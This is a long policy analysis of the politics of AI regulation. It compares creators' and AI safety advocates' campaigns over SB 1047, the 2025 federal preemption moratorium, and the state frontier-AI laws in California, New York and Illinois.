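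The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts safety advocates as the Baptists in Yandle's story. The sides match less well for the bootleggers, who supported the rules because they profited from them, since most of the AI industry has opposed safety rules. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes how large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered only a narrow class of advanced models. The governor vetoed the bill. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* also points to lobbying against regulation by Meta, IBM and the investor Marc Andreessen. Wei and colleagues note that some of the loudest warnings about capture have come from companies and investors who would have to obey the rules.

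How a rule affects competition depends on whom it covers. Suppose an audit costs $5m a year. That is 25% of revenue for a start-up earning $20m and 0.01% for a company earning $50bn, so a rule requiring everyone to have one would help the large company. SB 1047 applied mainly to models that cost more than $100m to train, which would have spared the start-up. Only three of the interviews by Wei and colleagues touched on using regulation against competitors, and one expert thought the idea made no sense when a single training run could cost billions.

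A safety rule can also benefit the companies it regulates and still improve safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, modelled a company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. A badly designed minimum standard for the second company can reduce overall safety, because the first relies on the second to meet the standard and does less safety work itself. A better rule can make the product safer and leave both companies better off, so their support for it would not be evidence of capture.

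*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety work deflects regulation. It describes a circular argument about evaluations, the tests developers use to look for dangerous abilities. Companies present the tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain level, but describe the science of testing as too young to support detailed laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited this immaturity during the SB 1047 debate as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". In the paper's account, more research then makes the voluntary system look more respectable, which allows legislation to be delayed again.

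Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests fail to protect people. The argument that the science is too immature for detailed rules is sometimes reasonable, since a law that fixed the wrong test in 2024 could have been useless by 2026. Legislators can deal with this by requiring companies to test and publish the results without specifying the method. Companies that make this argument but also oppose flexible rules are harder to defend.

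Rights holders could capture an AI regulator too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors, and lists media companies among the many other interests that might try to sway a central regulator. If safety advocates allied with a publisher, the new regulator might spend its time on training data instead of dangerous models.

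### What would count as proof

To tell capture from ordinary influence, an investigator would need to know what officials intended before the lobbying, what changed afterwards, and whether officials had a reason for the change apart from the lobbying.

| Charge | Evidence for capture | Evidence for ordinary influence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers blocked UK transparency duties | Officials drafted a workable duty and dropped it after developers objected, without checking the objections | Officials had recorded the same objections before any meeting |
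| Rights holders blocked the UK exception | Officials had good evidence that the public would gain, and ministers ignored it to please publishers | The benefits were still uncertain when ministers retreated |
| Safety rules protect leading laboratories | The laboratories opposed exemptions for small rivals and got them removed | They accepted duties that bound only themselves |
| Safety tests deflect regulation | Internal papers describe voluntary testing as a way to kill a bill, and legislators dropped it for that reason | The companies supported binding duties once better tests existed |

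The published evidence on the UK exception fits the right-hand column. Most of the documents that would settle the other three charges are private. British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings every quarter, but usually describe each one in a few words, so a reader can learn that a minister met OpenAI but not what either said about copyright.

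## What happened when creators and safety advocates were on the same side?

Creators and AI safety groups have rarely asked a government for the same thing, and the main examples are all American. In 2024 they urged the governor of California to sign a safety bill, and he vetoed it. In 2025 they twice urged Congress not to override state AI laws, and both times Congress left out the proposed override.

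### Hollywood and SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against disasters such as a pandemic or a severe cyberattack. Developers could choose the safeguards, but they had to share their safety plans with the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if a model caused harm. They also needed a way to shut the model down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024). The bill did not address copyright, deepfakes or actors' jobs.

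The performers' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047 anyway. In September 2024 it wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and called for support on X, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024). In the letter, the union described the bill's provisions on cyberattacks and bioweapons, but it gave deepfake pornography and the theft of members' likenesses as the reasons for its interest. SAG-AFTRA was tracking 18 other AI bills at the time, mostly about subjects like these. SB 1047 was the first AI bill it had backed that did not directly concern its own industry, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*.

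On 24 September more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and producers published a letter asking Newsom to sign the bill. They included Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and Shonda Rhimes, as well as SAG-AFTRA's president and chief negotiator. Several had helped Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021, and J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. The signatories thanked him for protecting artists in other bills and said this one was "about protecting everyone".

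One of the signatories wrote the letter, according to an anonymous source quoted by The Verge, but the bill's sponsors were also recruiting supporters. Their web page *Help spread the word!* offered creators and influencers talking points, draft scripts and feedback on videos. The comedian Adam Conover apparently used his own words. In his video he called much of the talk about a robot uprising "fluff and BS and marketing", but said that the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks. He and the safety researchers distrusted the same companies but disagreed about what AI might do.

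Other supporters of the bill included the service workers' union SEIU, Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investors Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress. After amendments, Anthropic decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Press reports from the final weeks did not name any major studio, record label or publisher among the supporters.

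### What Newsom signed and what he vetoed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how people would use them. He argued that a small specialised model might be more dangerous than a large one, so the law could give people a false sense of security. He did not dispute that the state should act before a catastrophe.

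Newsom had been more willing to sign bills that creators wanted for themselves. On 17 September he signed two bills on digital replicas at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters. On 28 September, the day before he vetoed SB 1047, he signed AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The National Association of Voice Actors had urged him to sign both AB 2013 and SB 1047.

Even before the veto, some celebrity supporters felt that Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills with such ceremony. He may not have planned it that way, but a politician who wants to keep an ally's goodwill can sign the bills that matter most to that ally and veto the one its partners care about. SAG-AFTRA had less reason than the safety groups to be angry about the veto.

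Hollywood's support had no visible effect on the decision. The union and the celebrities publicly joined the campaign after the legislature had passed the bill, so they were trying to persuade only Newsom, who had already heard from many other people. He told the Los Angeles Times that with such a bill it "depends on who the last person on the call was".

The support may have made the veto more awkward for Newsom. On the same day, he announced that experts would help the state develop workable protections (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). A year later, he signed a milder safety law. But he had political reasons to do something about AI even if no actor had written to him.

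### A ten-year ban on state laws

In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The R Street Institute had proposed the idea the year before, and Senator Ted Cruz championed it in the Senate, according to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Supporters said that companies could not reasonably comply with fifty sets of rules, and that the moratorium would give Congress time to write a single set.

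A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but everything in it has to concern the budget. Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to federal money, including a new $500m fund for AI. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) argues that this was a mistake, because opponents could then warn that states with AI laws might also lose their share of a $42bn broadband programme.

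Creators had their own interest in preserving state AI laws. The day after the House passed the bill, the Human Artistry Campaign sent the Senate's leaders *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), signed by 33 organisations, including SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and IATSE, the union for stage and film crews. The signatories objected that the moratorium would wipe out state laws on deepfakes and training data. They wrote that without disclosure laws, creators might find it impossible to prove that a developer had used their work.

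The signatories did not oppose preemption in principle. They accepted that a national standard could be useful, but said Congress normally sets a baseline of federal protection before it overrides the states. The trade body for the major record labels belongs to the Human Artistry Campaign but did not sign this letter, though it may have lobbied separately.

Many other groups opposed the moratorium. State officials wanted to keep their powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn counted 37 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors against it in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), while Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* put the number of attorneys general at 40. Child-safety groups worried about chatbot companions and sexual deepfakes, and trade unions worried about automation. AI safety groups wanted states to stay free to regulate the most advanced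 models.

### The Blackburn compromise

Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was her party's most outspoken critic of the moratorium. According to Chow's TIME profile, *Marsha Blackburn* (2025), two of her main causes were children's online safety and the Nashville music industry. The moratorium put at risk Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices.

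On Sunday 29 June 2025, Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise. The moratorium would last five years instead of ten, and it would exempt laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and a person's name, voice and likeness. The exemptions were a direct offer to creators and child-safety groups, and could have split them from the moratorium's other opponents.

But the exemption covered a law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. At 9.55 that evening, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, published an analysis of the new text. *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) concluded that the exemption would probably fail to protect the laws it named.

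If Tennessee used the ELVIS Act against a company whose software clones singers' voices, the company could argue that the act falls almost entirely on AI firms, so its burden is disproportionate and the moratorium still applies. Arnold and Bullock thought this was the most natural reading, partly because of where the drafters put a comma. Even if a court rejected this reading, Tennessee might spend years in litigation first.

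Opponents of the moratorium used this argument throughout the next day. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said that the loophole caught "even the ELVIS Act", in a statement that appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. More than 130 organisations signed a joint letter that devoted a paragraph to the act. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, another AI safety group, were among the first four signatories. The Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from AI, also signed. Only four signatories were musicians' groups. Three days earlier, many of the same organisations had sent a letter that barely mentioned creators and that no musicians' group signed.

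Creators also lobbied for themselves. Songwriters of North America (2025) told senators that state law had been the only accessible way for many songwriters to fight unauthorised use of their work. The Dramatists Guild gave its members a script for phoning their senators, and the Writers Guild of America East published the number to call. The AFL-CIO (2025), the main trade union federation, called the compromise "dangerously worse" than the original.

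### The night of the vote

Nguyen followed the events of Monday 30 June almost hour by hour:

- At 8am Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, persuaded Steve Bannon to give the first hour of his *War Room* show to attacking the compromise. Davis later said that 3,000 listeners had contacted senators 9,000 times.
- Around 6pm Bannon announced that Blackburn had dropped the deal.
- At 8pm she confirmed it, saying the text could let technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".
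- At 9pm she filed an amendment to remove the moratorium, together with the Democrat Maria Cantwell.
- At about 4am on Tuesday the Senate passed it by 99 votes to 1.

The contest was much closer than that vote suggests. Democrats and their allies had 47 seats. Two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, already opposed the moratorium, so Blackburn's vote made 50 and Susan Collins's made the 51 needed to remove it. Most other Republicans gave in only when it was clear that Trump would not speak up for the moratorium. If Blackburn had kept the deal and nobody else had changed sides, the moratorium's opponents would have had only 50 votes and it would have stayed in the bill.

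### Who deserves the credit

Nguyen's sources gave the credit to Bannon and Davis. Both men were describing their own success, and Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. But the Future of Life Institute's head of government affairs gave much the same account, and he is more credible because he was crediting others with a success his own side might have claimed. Chow instead emphasised criticism from child-safety campaigners, and Axios described heavy opposition from all sides.

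Creators probably mattered less directly. Music is an important industry in Tennessee, and musicians had already won a state law there, the ELVIS Act, that Blackburn wanted to protect. When she explained her position a week later, she gave it as her first example of a state law worth keeping. There is much less evidence that creators' organisations changed her mind by anything they did on the final day, since child-safety groups and Bannon were making the same complaint to her.

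The safety groups were lucky that the exemption Cruz's side drafted for the compromise did not really protect the ELVIS Act and child-safety laws. If it had, the compromise might have kept Blackburn's vote, and state rules on advanced AI could have been blocked for five years. Creators would still have objected because the exemption did not cover training-data laws, but it isn't clear that Blackburn would have opposed the compromise for that reason.

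### Preemption after the vote

Supporters of preemption tried again that November, when Republican leaders circulated new language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December congressional leaders left preemption out of the annual defence bill. *Arts, Entertainment, and Media Unions Applaud Exclusion of AI Moratorium* (Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO, 2025) shows that the creative unions were still on the same side as the safety groups.

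Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that a president has no power to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

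| Attempt | What it offered creators | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill, May–July 2025 | A conditional exemption for voice and likeness laws | Senate removed it |
| Language for the defence bill, late 2025 | Unclear | Congress left it out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | A promise that federal policy would respect copyright | In force, but cannot repeal state laws |
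| White House framework, March 2026 | A federal right over digital replicas | Congress has not enacted it |
| Federal Trade Commission's draft statement, July 2026 | Nothing specific | Still a proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Nothing specific, but it leaves their laws mostly alone | Its sponsors are rewriting the preemption clause |

No preemption statute had passed by December 2026, but blocking one in Congress did not fully protect the states. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker version. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Colorado's legislators had doubts about the law before the lawsuits, so the administration was not solely responsible for the change.

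### Whether creators made a separate peace

The White House framework of March 2026 backed protection against digital replicas and proposed a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of many state laws. EPIC said the same day that the framework offered little protection and promoted dangerous AI systems.

Parts of the entertainment industry were much more supportive. The Motion Picture Association's *MPA Statement on White House’s National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) welcomed the framework on the day it was published. SAG-AFTRA also welcomed it within a week, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*. The union urged Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, its priority bill on digital replicas. It praised the administration for recognising that American leadership in AI must go with "strong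 protections for human creativity", as quoted by Fox News.

The two sides did divide, at least in their public statements. But SAG-AFTRA hadn't broken its word. In its letter, the Human Artistry Campaign had objected to preemption without a federal baseline, and the White House was now proposing part of one. Welcoming a framework also takes much less effort than lobbying for its preemption clause, and there is no good evidence that SAG-AFTRA lobbied for the clause.

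Blackburn moved in a similar direction. In July 2025 she wrote that states should keep their powers until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as NO FAKES. In March 2026 she released a draft AI bill, and by April she was advertising support for it from advocates for creators and for children. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026) includes an endorsement of the President's call for "one rulebook for AI". Safety advocates who saw her as a defender of state laws had probably misread her, because she wanted certain protections and in 2025 they were available only through state laws.

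### A bill that would preempt only safety rules

A narrower bill may test the alliance harder than the moratorium did. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

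In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to publish risk-management frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In return, states could not place new obligations on developers for transparency about risk, independent audits or incident reporting.

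These are the subjects safety groups care about most. Tennessee could still protect its singers, and California could probably still require summaries of training data. The bill also leaves in place state laws that protect minors. Creators and child-safety groups would lose little if it passed, so they have much less reason to phone senators about it than they had in June 2025.

Whether safety advocates should oppose the bill is a separate question, because it would create federal duties that they have wanted for years. The answer depends heavily on how the bill would preempt state laws. Suppose the federal law required an audit every two years and a state required one every year. Under the July text, the state might have to drop its rule. In November, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would override only weaker state laws and let the state keep its yearly audit. Somebody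 would still have to decide which laws are weaker, which is harder when one law requires more frequent audits and another requires more thorough ones.

None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the House over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This Congress has only weeks left. Democrats take over the House in January, which improves the prospects of Trahan's version.

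### Signatures and staff time

Creators and safety researchers have also signed the same statements. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Bannon, the writer and actor Stephen Fry, the musician will.i.am and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

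The statement was useful publicity, and it showed politicians that concern about superintelligence was not confined to researchers or to one party. But it named no bill, regulator or penalty. Signing took a few minutes and committed no one to further action. Bannon and Fry would presumably disagree about most of what a law should contain.

Gordon-Levitt has done more than sign. He made a video for SB 1047, and in December 2025 he helped to found the Creators Coalition on AI with 17 others, including the film-maker Daniel Kwan and the actor Natasha Lyonne. The directors', writers', performers' and crews' unions all support it. Its four aims, as listed by the Copyright Alliance, are:

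- transparency, consent and payment for content and data;
- job protection and plans for the transition to AI;
- guardrails against misuse and deepfakes;
- "safeguarding humanity in the creative process".

Only the third comes close to safety-oriented regulation, and it is mainly about harm to people's likenesses. The last is about how people make art, though it sounds broader. The coalition wants to set shared standards for using AI in entertainment. Gordon-Levitt said that the threat to creators comes from companies' unethical business practices and "not from Generative AI as a technology". Many safety advocates, by contrast, believe that even a well-intentioned company could build something it cannot control.

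Performers' 2023 strike is the best guide to what they will give up for a cause. They stopped work for 118 days, and the use of AI was perhaps the biggest obstacle to a settlement. The comparison is rough because they were also striking over pay, but they have done nothing on that scale for safety rules. Their union supported SB 1047 with a letter, an appeal to members and its leaders' signatures. Nobody has published figures for the money or staff time the union spent on the bill, which was one of 19 AI bills it was following.

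This mostly agrees with Yandle's theory, which predicts that partners work hardest for the rules they profit from. SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 is a small exception, because its members stood to gain no more from the bill than anyone else. The richest rights holders, the studios and major labels, did not support the bill.

### Blocking a bill and passing one

Opponents of the moratorium could work together without agreeing on what should replace it. Greenpeace and the Institute for Family Studies both signed the letter of 30 June 2025, though they would struggle to agree on an AI law. Supporters of SB 1047, by contrast, needed a bill that both houses would pass and the governor would sign. Each amendment that won somebody over, such as those that satisfied Anthropic, risked disappointing someone else.

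The results fit the prediction that safety advocates do better at resisting preemption than at passing statutes. But creators also had more at stake in the moratorium, which threatened laws they had already won, than in SB 1047, which offered them nothing. Either difference could explain why creators did more in 2025 and why the outcome was better. A serious campaign by creators against a bill that preempted only safety laws would help separate the two explanations, as would a safety bill that gave creators something they wanted.

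Hollywood's support was not enough to get California's SB 1047 signed in 2024. The next year, the state's legislature passed an AI safety law, but creators failed to get their own copyright bills through, which Politico called a "disappointing outing."

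## Which of the creators' advantages do safety advocates lack?

Safety advocates look weaker than creators in almost every way. Creators were defending a legal right, and before the fight over AI began they already had trade bodies, famous supporters and friendly ministers. Yet by July 2026 three American states had passed laws on severe risks from advanced AI. Either some of the creators' advantages matter less than they seem to, or safety advocates have found substitutes for them.

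### A right to go to court

A novelist who finds her book in a pirate library can sue without any help from politicians. Enough authors had that right for a class action to get $1.5bn from Anthropic. Nobody has a similar right to be protected from a dangerous AI model. Someone injured by a model may be able to sue afterwards, but someone who only faces a higher risk of injury usually cannot.

The new state laws do little to change this, because they rely on public officials for enforcement. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the safety law, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1m, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company with $50bn in revenue, that is 0.002% of revenue. An attorney general who is busy or unsympathetic can decide not to pursue a violation, whereas a lawyer who would receive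 a share of a copyright settlement has a financial reason to sue.

Existing laws can help where AI may already have hurt someone. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, as Hashim and Irwin reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). They followed the model of a consumer-protection case between New Mexico and Meta, so they did not need a new statute. But nobody can bring such a case over a harm that has not happened, such as an AI-enabled pandemic.

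### Losses that people can see

People could easily understand what a songwriter stood to lose, even though creators could not fully document their losses either. Most artists in one British survey did not know whether developers had used their work.

SB 53, California's 2025 safety law, addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. If the law succeeds in preventing such incidents, there will be no victims of them to campaign for it.

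Disclosed incidents could partly take the place of victims. Developers now have to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. But lawmakers limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, so the theft of a model's weights would not count until it led to someone being hurt. The reports are also exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the office will give legislators an anonymized annual summary, so campaigners may learn how many incidents occurred but not whose models were involved.

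Warnings from employees may be more persuasive, because it is hard to dismiss the people who build the models as ignorant or hostile to technology. Some of them supported SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but only if their job involves assessing or managing such risks. A late amendment removed protection for contractors. New York dropped the equivalent section from its law.

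### Members and famous supporters

Creators' unions and trade bodies had members and a regular income long before AI companies wanted their work. Safety groups mostly lack both. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists 48 supporters of the bill, of which only three are unions or union federations, and none is a creators' union. Most of the others are campaign groups, research organisations and small companies. A group like Redwood Research can explain how a model might evade its developer's control, but it doesn't have thousands of members it can get to write to a governor.

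Safety advocates also disagree about what to ask for. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a dispute between those who want developers to stop making models more capable and those who want the most responsible developers to stay ahead. Creators argued about how to share the money, but nearly all agreed that developers should ask permission before using their work.

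Safety advocates do have well-known spokespeople. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped invent the technology they warn about, and some actors have joined them. But an actor has less authority to speak about bioweapons than Paul McCartney has to speak about songs.

### Somebody in government to speak for them

Culture ministers are supposed to look after creative industries, and 15 of them asked the European Commission for new copyright legislation in November 2026. No government department is similarly responsible for people who might be hurt by advanced AI.

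New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to enforce the law, issue rules and publish an annual report on AI safety, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Developers will pay for the office through fees. A regulator should not lobby for stronger laws, but the office's annual reports could give legislators a regular reason to return to the subject, much as the statutory report did in Britain.

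President Trump's Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October. Hashim and Irwin reported that it commissioned a study of AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and ordered work on incident reporting. This gives AI safety a place in the federal government, but a task force that depends on one president's interest may not last.

### Who wins if nothing happens

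The biggest difference between the two campaigns is that existing law already protects creators when a proposal fails. A British developer needs permission to copy a novel for commercial training, so rights holders kept that protection whenever ministers postponed an exception. In a state without a safety law, postponing a bill leaves developers free to release a model without publishing anything about its risks.

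Suppose a bill must clear a committee and a full vote in each of two chambers and then get the governor's signature. If it has an 80% chance at each of these five stages, it has only a 33% chance of becoming law (0.8⁵). Its opponents have a 67% chance of blocking it, even though their chance at each stage is only 20%. This advantage helps rights holders when they oppose a copyright exception, but it helps developers when they oppose a safety law.

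Delay also changes which arguments are worth making. An opponent of a safety bill can ask for another study, or say that Congress should act first, and hope the session ends, without having to prove that the risk is imaginary. In Britain, requests for more evidence helped the creators instead, because ministers were unlikely to legislate for a copyright exception before officials had finished the economic assessment.

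Rights holders lose something by waiting, because American developers keep training on their work abroad. But if British law stays as it is, they have at least part of what they want. Safety advocates worry that a new model could do irreversible harm before there is a law to prevent it, so a year's delay may be worse for them than losing a year's licence fees would be for a publisher.

The side that blocks a bill has to keep blocking it, because the bill can return the next year. In the example, a bill that comes back three times has a 70% chance of passing at least once, assuming each attempt is independent. Developers got another chance in Britain and Australia after losing the first time, as did California's safety advocates after SB 1047 failed. A law, however, stays until somebody repeals or overrides it. Safety advocates therefore have the harder task at first but may get the more durable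 win.

Safety advocates do have the default on their side when they defend an existing state law against preemption, because opponents need Congress or the courts to remove it. They had this advantage in the 2025 fight over the moratorium. It is weaker when a law has barely started. Illinois will not require audits until January 2028, so Congress could override that duty before any developer has had to comply.

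At the federal level, the default is still that no new safety law passes. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expected the Democrats' large gains in November 2026 to make strong legislation much more likely. But even with 56 Senate seats, the upper end of his estimate, the Democrats would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and then Trump's signature.

### SB 53 in California

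Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, tried again in 2025 with a much narrower bill, SB 53. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. Labour and civil society groups supported it, and Anthropic was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic said it preferred the bill's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

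The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade bodies said they would oppose it unless lawmakers amended it. Lawmakers did amend it, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out what they gave up to meet these objections:

- They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
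- They cut the maximum fine from $10m to $1m.
- They raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100m to $500m.
- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.
- They let companies keep their risk assessments of models used internally out of public view.
- They stopped cities and counties from regulating the same models.

Large developers must still publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessments. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The law does not set a minimum level of safety for models, so a company could comply by publishing and following a vague framework while doing little to reduce the risk.

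California's Assembly passed the final version of SB 53 by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate passed it by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). The law took effect in January 2026.

### The RAISE Act in New York

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2025, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. Its supporters included the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* shows that eight trade bodies and think tanks signed a joint letter against it, along with an AI policy expert at a ninth organisation. Tech:NYC, which represents Google and Meta, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill, according to the National Law Review.

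A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it the following year. After both chambers had passed the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to cross out most of it and substitute California's text almost word for word, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported. She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

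Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the law's original and final versions. Lawmakers dropped annual independent audits, whistleblower protections and a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fine fell from $10m to $1m for a first violation and from $30m to $3m for later ones.

The sponsors won some concessions in the negotiations, including the new office. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and the duty begins once they reasonably believe one has happened. Their safety plans must describe in detail how they "handle" risks, while California requires only that they describe how they "approach" them, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

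Hochul signed the act in December 2025, a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed its alignment with California, and GRIP reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. Some opponents ended up pleased, which suggests that the sponsors had to concede a lot.

### SB 315 in Illinois

The Illinois law, SB 315, is harder to explain as a case of industry weakening a bill. Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored it in the Senate, and Representative Daniel Didech championed it in the House. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes how other technology companies lobbied hard against it. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald.

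Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026. It follows the California model but requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year, a requirement that California and New York both removed from their bills. Supporters accepted some limits. The audit requirement takes effect a year after the rest of the law, and cities cannot make their own AI rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

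The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. If the company has promised in its framework to test each model's ability to help with bioweapons, the auditor can find out whether it ran the test, but that doesn't establish that the test was any good.

| | Independent audit | Maximum fine | Whistleblower protection | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | $1m | Yes, for some employees | January 2026 |
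| RAISE Act | No | $1m, then $3m | Removed | January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | $1m, then $3m | Yes | January 2027, except audits |

### Why these laws passed

The three laws are evidence against the most pessimistic version of the theory, in which a few organised companies can always stop a rule that protects everybody a little. Wilson's idea of political entrepreneurs helps explain how the laws passed, since Wiener and Bores kept working on bills that had few organised beneficiaries.

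The bills also required relatively little. SB 53's supporters told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". A developer that already publishes a safety framework loses less by having to publish one than a developer that has to buy licences for millions of books. The bills' common template lowered compliance costs further, because companies can reuse much of their work for California in New York and Illinois.

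Developers were divided too. Anthropic's support in California made it harder to claim that no company could accept the bill, and OpenAI's support in Illinois meant the remaining opponents could not count two of the best-known developers as allies. The laws mainly burden companies with more than $500m in revenue, so Anthropic and OpenAI were not backing rules that affected only smaller competitors. They may still have preferred modest state laws to stricter ones that might have followed a scandal.

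Legislators cut the provisions that the theory predicts they would cut. California and New York kept disclosure duties but dropped audits, and New York also dropped the power to stop a release. Illinois shows that a state legislating later can restore some of what earlier laws left out. None of the three laws lets a regulator refuse permission for a dangerous model, which would be the closest equivalent to creators' right to refuse a licence.

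### What voters say about AI

In an exit poll at the November 2026 midterms, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is a large share for a subject few candidates mentioned a few years earlier, but it is weak evidence of support for safety laws. The question combined AI with data centres, so the 56% may include people who were angry about electricity bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more voters named other concerns, such as corruption and the cost of living. Hashim thought AI had not decided how people voted, except in some local races and ballot measures.

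Voters opposed data centres in 40 of those 41 ballot measures. Residents who oppose a data centre know where it will be and who will live next to it, so they are more like creators than like the possible victims of a future AI disaster.

### The money in the midterms

Safety advocates now have large sums to spend on elections, which creators mostly did without. American super PACs can raise unlimited money for campaign advertising as long as they do not coordinate it with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) distinguishes three groups of these super PACs.

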